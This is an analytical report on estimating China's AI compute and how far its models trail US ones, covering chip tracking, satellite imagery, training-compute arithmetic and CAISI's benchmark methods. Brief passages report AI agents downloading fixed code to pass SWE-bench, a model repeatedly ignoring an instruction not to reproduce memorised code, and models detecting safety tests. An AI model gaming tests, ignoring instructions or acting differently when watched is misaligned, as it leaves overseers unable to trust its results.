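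Rented chips are easy to miss or to assign to the wrong country. Customs records place them in Malaysia, for example, and Epoch AI's ownership data list them under their owner, regardless of who uses them. A company can also lose access to rented chips more easily than to chips it owns, because the provider or a foreign government can end the rental.

In November 2026, Washington tried to restrict remote access to US AI chips abroad. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure overseas capacity before new rules arrived. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued the rules, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the details. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any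 data centre that will provide companies based in China, or in some 20 other countries, with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need one. Nvidia then told server makers to stop shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries, though CNA's sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary.

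If the rules hold, the forecast of a third by the end of 2027 will probably be too high. The rules may also improve the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American officials would then know much more about rented compute, though they might not publish it.

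### China's total

Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones brings the total to about 1.9 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone means the total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, and at the upper end more than half would have been smuggled. These figures exclude rented chips.

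Chinese figures can give a similar total, depending on the precision of the operations they count. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute, or 277 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that this was about 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,600 EFLOPS nationally. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Chinese total is therefore about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones.

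ChinaTalk has also estimated China's installed stock of AI chips from how much AI computing Chinese users need. This requires a guess at how much of the stock is running at any moment, and ChinaTalk assumes 10 to 30%. Changing that assumption by one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents, and moving from one end of the range to the other changes it threefold.

Any such total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months worldwide. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would increase China's end-of-2025 stock by almost half.

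### Buildings, cooling and electricity

Tracking chips gives a national total but rarely shows where the chips are installed. Epoch finds sites by searching news, company announcements, social media and satellite images, then measures their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the chillers and cooling towers limits how much power the servers can draw.

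Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes this kind of work at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch saw these smears on the first building's cooling towers in June 2025 and concluded that the building was running. In March 2026, there was water vapour above that building but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Another building started running in August, bringing the site to an estimated 170 MW of server power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power.

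The photographs support the 170 MW estimate much better than the 81,000 figure. Epoch inferred the type of chip from company disclosures and what Huawei had available, and it assumes the racks are about 76% full based on a figure reported for the surrounding district. Epoch estimated the next opening date, 22 December 2026, from a local government notice in September plus three months for installing servers, so the date is less precise than it looks.

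Power can also be a poor guide to compute. Epoch expects Horinger's server power to double by early 2028 while its compute grows by only about three quarters. Satellite images can still help check exaggerated claims. When Elon Musk announced that his Colossus 2 data centre had reached 1 GW, satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

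A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw from the network, but the site may draw much less or generate some of its own. Electricity records would show actual use, though outsiders need the utility's cooperation to get them. Even then, a large steady load doesn't prove that a site runs AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and that the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

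### How much has been located

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory studied whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI. Using Epoch's data, they counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the facilities it had identified held only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch elsewhere treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock.

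Most of the other 85% is not hidden. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, and five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, the paper assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole. It estimates that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. This sets only a very loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a million H100-equivalents is nearly the size of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre Epoch knows of.

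Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect unconcealed data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW. Smaller sites have less distinctive cooling and could be mistaken for many more ordinary buildings. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Failing to find a small site is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

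This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They add that developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, so the size of the largest building may matter less.

### What people inside can add

Customs records and photographs don't show what the chips are doing, but employees and some suppliers and customers know. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage useful for every part of the problem, from finding hidden data centres to checking what a known one has trained. They warn that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

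Public examples are hard to judge. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, an analyst can learn more about how chips are used from his claim than from any import total, but he made it in a social media post. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks a leaked transcript of remarks about DeepSeek's computing and Huawei's hardware against technical papers and supply-chain data. Checking an insider's account this way is sensible because even an honest insider may know only some of the facts.

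### From megawatts to operations

Suppose an analyst has found a site with 200 MW of power for its servers and wants to know how large a model the site could train. An H100 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of the rest of the server, so if the site uses only H100s, it can power about 154,000 of them.

Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak they actually achieve, and 35% is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

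154,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For scale, the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The calculation is simple, but most of the inputs are probably guesses. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, so 200 MW would power about 95,000 H100-equivalents of similar Huawei hardware. If the chips were Nvidia B200s drawing 1.8 kW each, the same power would support about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the estimate with one assumption changed at a time, then with the changes combined.

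| Assumption | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| H100s, 35% utilisation, whole site training | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia B200s | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| A quarter of the site training | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei chips, 20% utilisation, a quarter training | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| B200s, 50% utilisation, whole site training | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

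The highest result is about 29 times the lowest, even though the analyst knew the site's power exactly. Other mistakes would widen the gap. If the 200 MW covered the whole facility, including cooling, the analyst should first divide it by about 1.3, the typical ratio according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, the same chips could do up to twice as many operations.

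A factor of 29 exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each pair of values in the table marks a 90% range and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of about seven. But the errors may not be independent. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a site with Huawei chips probably has lower utilisation too, which makes the real range somewhat wider.

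The largest uncertainty is how much of the site is used to train a model rather than to answer users' questions. A reliable inside source who knew that share would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of seven to a factor of about four.

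## Measuring a rival's models by testing them

An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a developer had would still have to guess how good its models were. If a model is open-weight, the analyst can run it and find out. CAISI, the American testing centre, has done this with several leading Chinese models since 2025. Yet estimates of how far China trailed in 2026 ranged from two to nine months, mostly because people used different tests and converted scores into months differently.

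### Running someone else's model

CAISI gives its fullest account of the method in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released that June. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It avoided Z.ai's online service, which might have behaved differently from the downloaded model. Testing this way also keeps the test questions from the developer.

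Large models are hard to set up, and a wrong setting can make a capable one score badly. CAISI therefore checks its set-up by trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek reported a score of 90.1% on it for its V4 Pro model, according to International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*, and CAISI got 90%. This match rules out gross errors, but it is weaker evidence that the set-up works for long tasks with tools, because GPQA involves neither.

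For those tasks the tester supplies a scaffold, a program that lets the model type commands, read the results and try again. CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and the same budget, which on its hacking puzzles is one million "weighted tokens" per task. A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or less. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token it reads, including those it rereads at each step, counts another 2%. A model that wrote 300,000 tokens and read one million new ones, or 20 million counting rereading, would have used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, nearly its whole budget.

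The same number of tokens costs much more on some models than on others. International Business Times reports that V4 Pro costs about $3.48 per million tokens and Anthropic's top model about $25. For the same money, an attacker could therefore run V4 Pro for roughly seven times as many tokens.

Elicitation also affects the scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from open-source Python projects, CAISI's scores are about seven points lower than others'. It gave V4 74% where DeepSeek reported 80.6%, and it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81% where the published figure is 88.7%. CAISI thinks prompts, scaffolds and budgets are the likely cause. The gap between the two models is similar in both sets of scores, but an analyst who compared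 DeepSeek's 80.6% for V4 with CAISI's 81% for GPT-5.5 would conclude that the models were level. Even one tester's scores may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI notes in its *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

A model can also score badly because it refuses to help. For the comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models without the outer safety filters that ordinary customers get, to measure their full capability. GLM-5.2 has no such filters when someone runs it privately, and in a separate check it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, so refusals probably didn't lower its cyber scores. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models increasingly detect when they are being tested. V4 Pro's written reasoning, for instance, included a statement that a scenario was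 probably fictional. That finding came from safety tests, and detecting a capability test would matter only if the model then did worse on purpose.

Testers have fewer options before a model's weights are released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and its overall cyber estimate has an unusually wide margin of error.

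### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, the month it was released, and published the results on 1 May. The evaluation used nine benchmarks across five domains. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
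| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in well-known software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
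| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and not far behind in science, but it trails badly on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. CAISI had found a similar pattern when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

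Averaging the nine percentages would treat a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. CAISI instead uses a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students and questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

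If capability equals difficulty, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The more capability exceeds difficulty, the closer that chance gets to 100%. Neither number is known in advance, so CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce a large grid of successes and failures. For the V4 report, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some benchmarks older than the nine in the table. CAISI gave each domain equal weight.

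CAISI then puts capability on a scale like chess ratings. Adding 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) by ten, and adding 200 multiplies them by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 (with a 95% margin of 28 either way), Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

GPT-5.5 therefore leads V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 and it should succeed about 93% of the time (14/15). If V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 60% of the time. If V4 succeeds 90% of the time, the same lead only raises the success rate to about 99%.

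No benchmark in the table with a usable difference shows a factor close to 14. On CTF-Archive, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times V4's. One reason is that the factor applies to a single task, while a benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can. Suppose both models solve a third of the tasks, neither can solve another third, and the weaker model solves a fifth of the rest. The weaker model scores 40% overall. A model with 14 times its odds on each task in the last third would solve about 78% of them and score 59% overall, which makes its odds on the whole benchmark only about twice as good.

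The bigger simplification is using one number for everything a model can do. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, even though its overall rating is 199 points lower. A single rating implies that the higher-rated model has an edge on every kind of task, so it can't show that one model is better at competition problems and the other at hacking. For its later cyber comparisons, CAISI fitted a separate scale to the cyber results, which makes more sense for anyone worried about attacks.

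In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) worry that the standard fitting tools may not suit AI benchmarks. The tools were developed for human exams, which have many students and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, and the models' capabilities may bunch together. Epoch AI's capability index, as described in its *Methodology*, estimates one difficulty for each benchmark rather than for each question, so it can also use results from testers who publish only total scores.

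### Eight months or two

CAISI converts a score into a lag by finding the American model that reached the same level earlier. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. If GPT-5 scored exactly 800, American models gained 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error corresponds to only about half a month.

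The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported itself, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Developers prefer tests on which their models do well, but DeepSeek also published some results where V4 did worse than its rivals. International Business Times lists several, including a score of 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

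The same thing happened with DeepSeek's next model, V4.1 Flash. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on benchmarks at its September launch. Early third-party evidence showed a very good model for the price, but no clear lead in capability.

CAISI's figures show how much an overall comparison of V4 and GPT-5 depends on a few tests. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks it later used to test V4. V4 scored higher on all four, with 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% against 92% on SMT. These comparisons are rough, because CAISI may have changed its settings in between. But if V4 is no better than GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse on other tests, presumably the three where it is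 far behind the newer models.

Those three also count for a lot. CAISI gave V4 only one abstract reasoning test and one cyber test, so each makes up a whole domain, while the three mathematics tests share one. For the cyber score, CAISI ran V4 on a subset of the hacking puzzles and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest.

The estimate of an eight-month lag could still be right. For judging danger, the three tests should probably carry as much weight as they do, because breaking into a network is more like a long, unfamiliar job than a maths exam. But someone who wanted a chemistry tutor would hardly notice the lag.

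### Remembered answers

Contamination means a model has already been exposed to the test questions or their answers, usually in its training data. SWE-bench is easily contaminated because the software's developers fixed the bugs long ago and published the fixes. Epoch AI adds that the benchmark mostly covers simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects, so a high score may not predict performance on private code.

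A model can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI used to give its agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install software they needed. When CAISI searched the transcripts, it found that agents had used this access to download newer versions of the code in which the bug was already fixed.

The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The test allowed this. In another test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so.

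An attacker targeting popular open-source software may not care whether a model finds a vulnerability by reasoning or from memory, but memory doesn't help against a company's private software. An analyst assessing the threat to private software therefore needs held-out tests, which is why PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are useful.

Even held-out tests are not completely secret. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of outside organisations may have seen them. CAISI also can't download the American models, so it has to send them its questions through cloud services. PortBench's secrecy therefore depends partly on how those services handle the questions. When CAISI runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't see the questions. If this difference affects the scores, it favours the American models.

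### Should anyone believe CAISI?

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI isn't a neutral party. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules meant to slow Chinese AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It adds that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, showed a fairly steady one.

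CAISI responds to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to the whole suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This is a good answer, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because an evaluator who has already tested several Chinese models knows roughly where they are weak and could design a suite around those weaknesses.

The better defence is that the bad results don't all come from CAISI's secret test. An outside foundation runs ARC-AGI-2, and CTF-Archive draws on challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. Others can also test the same weights on their own questions. Japan's AI Safety Institute did this with GLM-5.3 and published its results on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

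The disagreement over the widening gap may be smaller than it looks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out about two months apart, but their scores differ by 261 points. When the leader improves that fast, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points grows.

CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise. To choose an American model to compare with V4, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Filtering by price removes exactly the American models against which V4 would look much cheaper. Committing to the benchmarks in advance doesn't answer this objection, which is about the choice of comparison model.

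CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini is defensible, because buyers want to know what equal performance costs elsewhere and the model's rating of 749 is close to V4's 800. But this makes the cost comparison depend on CAISI's estimate of V4's capability. If V4 is as good as Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's tests suggest, it should be compared with much more expensive models. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures.

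The result was still awkward for the US government. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance. An agency that simply wrote what its government wanted would probably not have reversed that finding.

### Scores near the top of a test

In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed US models by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the scores behind that figure. On LiveBench, a mixed set of questions, puzzles and tasks, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is about 3% of 83.4.

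The table treats both LiveBench scores as success rates and lists them beside PortBench. PortBench measures the share of hidden checks that a rewritten program passes, so its odds apply to individual checks, not whole programs.

| | Chinese model | American model | Gap by Bloomberg's method | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 81.1 (odds 4.3) | 83.4 (odds 5.0) | 3% | 1.2 |
| PortBench | 44 (odds 0.79) | 78 (odds 3.5) | 44% | 4.5 |

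These are different models from different months, so some of the contrast may be real progress. But a percentage gap also shrinks by itself as scores rise. Suppose the leader's odds of success are always 1.5 times the follower's. When the leader scores 60%, the follower scores 50%, and Bloomberg's method gives a gap of 17%. When the leader scores 90%, the follower scores 86%, and the gap is 5%. This effect may explain part of the fall from 15% to 3%.

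Using odds corrects for this only while the models still fail enough problems to count. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so V4's 97% and GPT-5.5's 100% differ by about one problem. GPT-5.5 might be far better at mathematics, but the test has no harder problems that would reveal the difference.

V4.1 Flash did less well in an October ranking that International Business Times cites, scoring 39.5 on a widely used intelligence index. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the smaller and faster American models, scored 43.4 and 40.9. Even on LiveBench, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

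### How far behind, according to whom

Some people give estimates without citing any test. In the summer of 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that American models remained six to nine months ahead. The "best guess" of his counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, was about six months. Both spoke in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, where Chhabra said distillation was a major reason the lead was so small.

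In July, UK AISI tested only cyber skills, comparing GLM-5.2 with older American models on narrow tasks and on longer attacks that the model carries out by itself. UK AISI said the gap was larger beyond the narrow tasks, in a remark quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). CAISI published its newer estimate, for GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Straits Times reports that estimate in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

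| Date in 2026 | Source | What it covers | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| May | DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI reads them | V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, longer attacks | About 7 months |
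| Summer | Chhabra, Anthropic | Best models in general | 6 to 9 months |
| Summer | Baker, OpenAI | Best models in general | About 6 months |
| September | CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% lower score |

Sorting the rows by subject removes much of the disagreement. The tests of general capability show a lag of six to eight months, apart from the ones DeepSeek picked. The cyber tests show a lag of about four months, or seven for longer attacks. The cyber lag seems to have shrunk. The British institute had put Chinese developers six to ten months behind in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) therefore had fairly strong evidence for its November statement that the assumption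 of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The evidence for extending that statement to AI in general is much weaker.

It's less clear that the general lag fell from eight months to six between May and July. On the tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro except at the hacking puzzles, and it was slightly worse on PortBench. CAISI's July results also include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas, so some of the improvement may come from the change of tests.

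The estimates tied to one model's release also measure the lag near its smallest. V4 Pro was about eight months behind when it came out in April. If no Chinese company had released anything better by July, the lag would have grown to about eleven months, even with no change in anyone's ability to build models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, which does not necessarily conflict with the lower estimates from the summer. Two estimates of the lag are comparable only if they were made about the same length of time after a major release.

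## Why counts of hardware and benchmark scores give different answers

By 2026, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by six to eight months on general tests. But by one estimate, the leading American AI companies had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and a simple calculation from that ratio gives a lag of nearly two years. The measured lag and the compute estimate may both be about right. The calculation is wrong because chips don't limit the quality of a rival's models the way launchers limit the number of missiles it can fire.

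### A missile, a chip and a model

| | Missile | AI chip | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Missiles or launchers | Chips, or H100-equivalents | No useful one, since anyone with the file can make more copies |
| Visibility | Satellites can photograph silos | Sits indoors, but large data centres show | A file, which outsiders see only if the developer releases it |
| Time to build | Months or years | Months, in a factory that took years to build | Months for a new model |
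| Cost of another copy | Millions of dollars | Thousands of dollars or more | Almost nothing, apart from the chips to run it |
| Speed of improvement | Slow refits | The hardware stays the same, but better software gets more out of it | Weeks of further training, or a day's work on better tools |
| What a test of one shows | Roughly what the type can do, but not how often it fails | What the same type of chip can do, but not how well thousands work together | What every identical copy can do |

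In 1961, the Soviet Union had about four ICBM launchers, so it could fire about four ICBMs in an opening attack, however good each one was. To fire 400, it would have needed factories, launch sites and several years, and satellites would have photographed much of the work. The number of AI models doesn't limit capability in this way. If ten military units want the same model, somebody can copy the file ten times in an afternoon. A company can also release a mediocre model in March, train it further on the same chips, and release a much better version in May.

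Testing a model also differs from testing a missile. Missiles from one factory vary slightly, so engineers have to fire many of them to learn how often they fail. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so testing one in effect tests them all. But anyone with a copy can then train it further or give it better tools, and the old test result no longer describes it.

### How large a lag should the chips produce?

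ChinaTalk credits the 16-fold figure to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The figure is the ratio of the compute available to the top American AI companies to that available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries, which is a different claim. Other national estimates are lower. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates give the United States a 72% share and China 10%, a ratio of about seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has 75% of total performance and China 15%, a ratio of five.

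80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That figure covers only production, so it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

To turn a ratio into a lag, an analyst can ask when the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. If the leader's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the ratio is *R*, the answer is

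lag in years = ln *R* / ln *g*

With a ratio of 16 and fivefold annual growth, the lag is 2.77 / 1.61 = 1.72 years, or about 21 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a slower growth rate of 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models, which would make the lag about 24 months.

The calculation assumes that the follower also uses methods that are 21 months old. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A Chinese company that knows today's methods but has a sixteenth of the chips should therefore beat the American model of 21 months ago. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates a lag of 13 months from the historical relation between compute and capability. That would follow if a year of progress in compute and methods together were equivalent to a thirteenfold increase in compute, for example fivefold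 from more compute and 2.6-fold from better methods.

The table applies both conversions to the different ratios.

| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Lag if methods are equally old | Lag at IFP's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers in one dataset (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 5 | 12 months | 8 months |
| Compute added in each country since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| National compute (RAND) | 10 | 17 months | 11 months |
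| Top AI companies (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 16 | 21 months | 13 months |

If the compute ratio is fivefold, IFP's rate predicts a lag of about eight months, which matches what the testers found. If it is 16-fold, the predicted lag is five to seven months longer than the one they found, and that difference needs explaining. Anyone who estimates how much Chinese companies gain by copying American models is therefore also assuming, perhaps without noticing, how much compute those companies have.

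### A country's chips and one training run

A model comes out of one company's training run, which uses only some of that company's chips and an even smaller share of the country's. The rest are used to answer users' questions or run experiments, or belong to competitors. This complicates the claim in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

Suppose American companies have 16 units of compute and Chinese companies have one. If the largest American training run uses 5% of the American total and the largest Chinese run uses 20% of the Chinese total, the runs use 0.8 and 0.2 units. That is a fourfold gap, or about six and a half months at IFP's rate. The percentages are invented, but a follower with fewer customers could plausibly use a larger share of its compute for training. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million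 monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

The few estimates for particular models suggest a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's earlier o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, though Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative. Chinese companies also can't put all their compute into one run. MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. American compute is concentrated enough that individual tech giants have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. So the national ratio could overstate or understate the gap between the best training runs.

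### Learning from the leader

A follower can save compute by copying methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works also helps, as it did for the Soviet bomb designers.

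Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because American companies also copy Chinese methods, especially published ones. Copying also takes time, since even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

That delay fits the measured lags fairly well. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did. SemiAnalysis adds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation, but that trend can't continue for long while training a model takes months.

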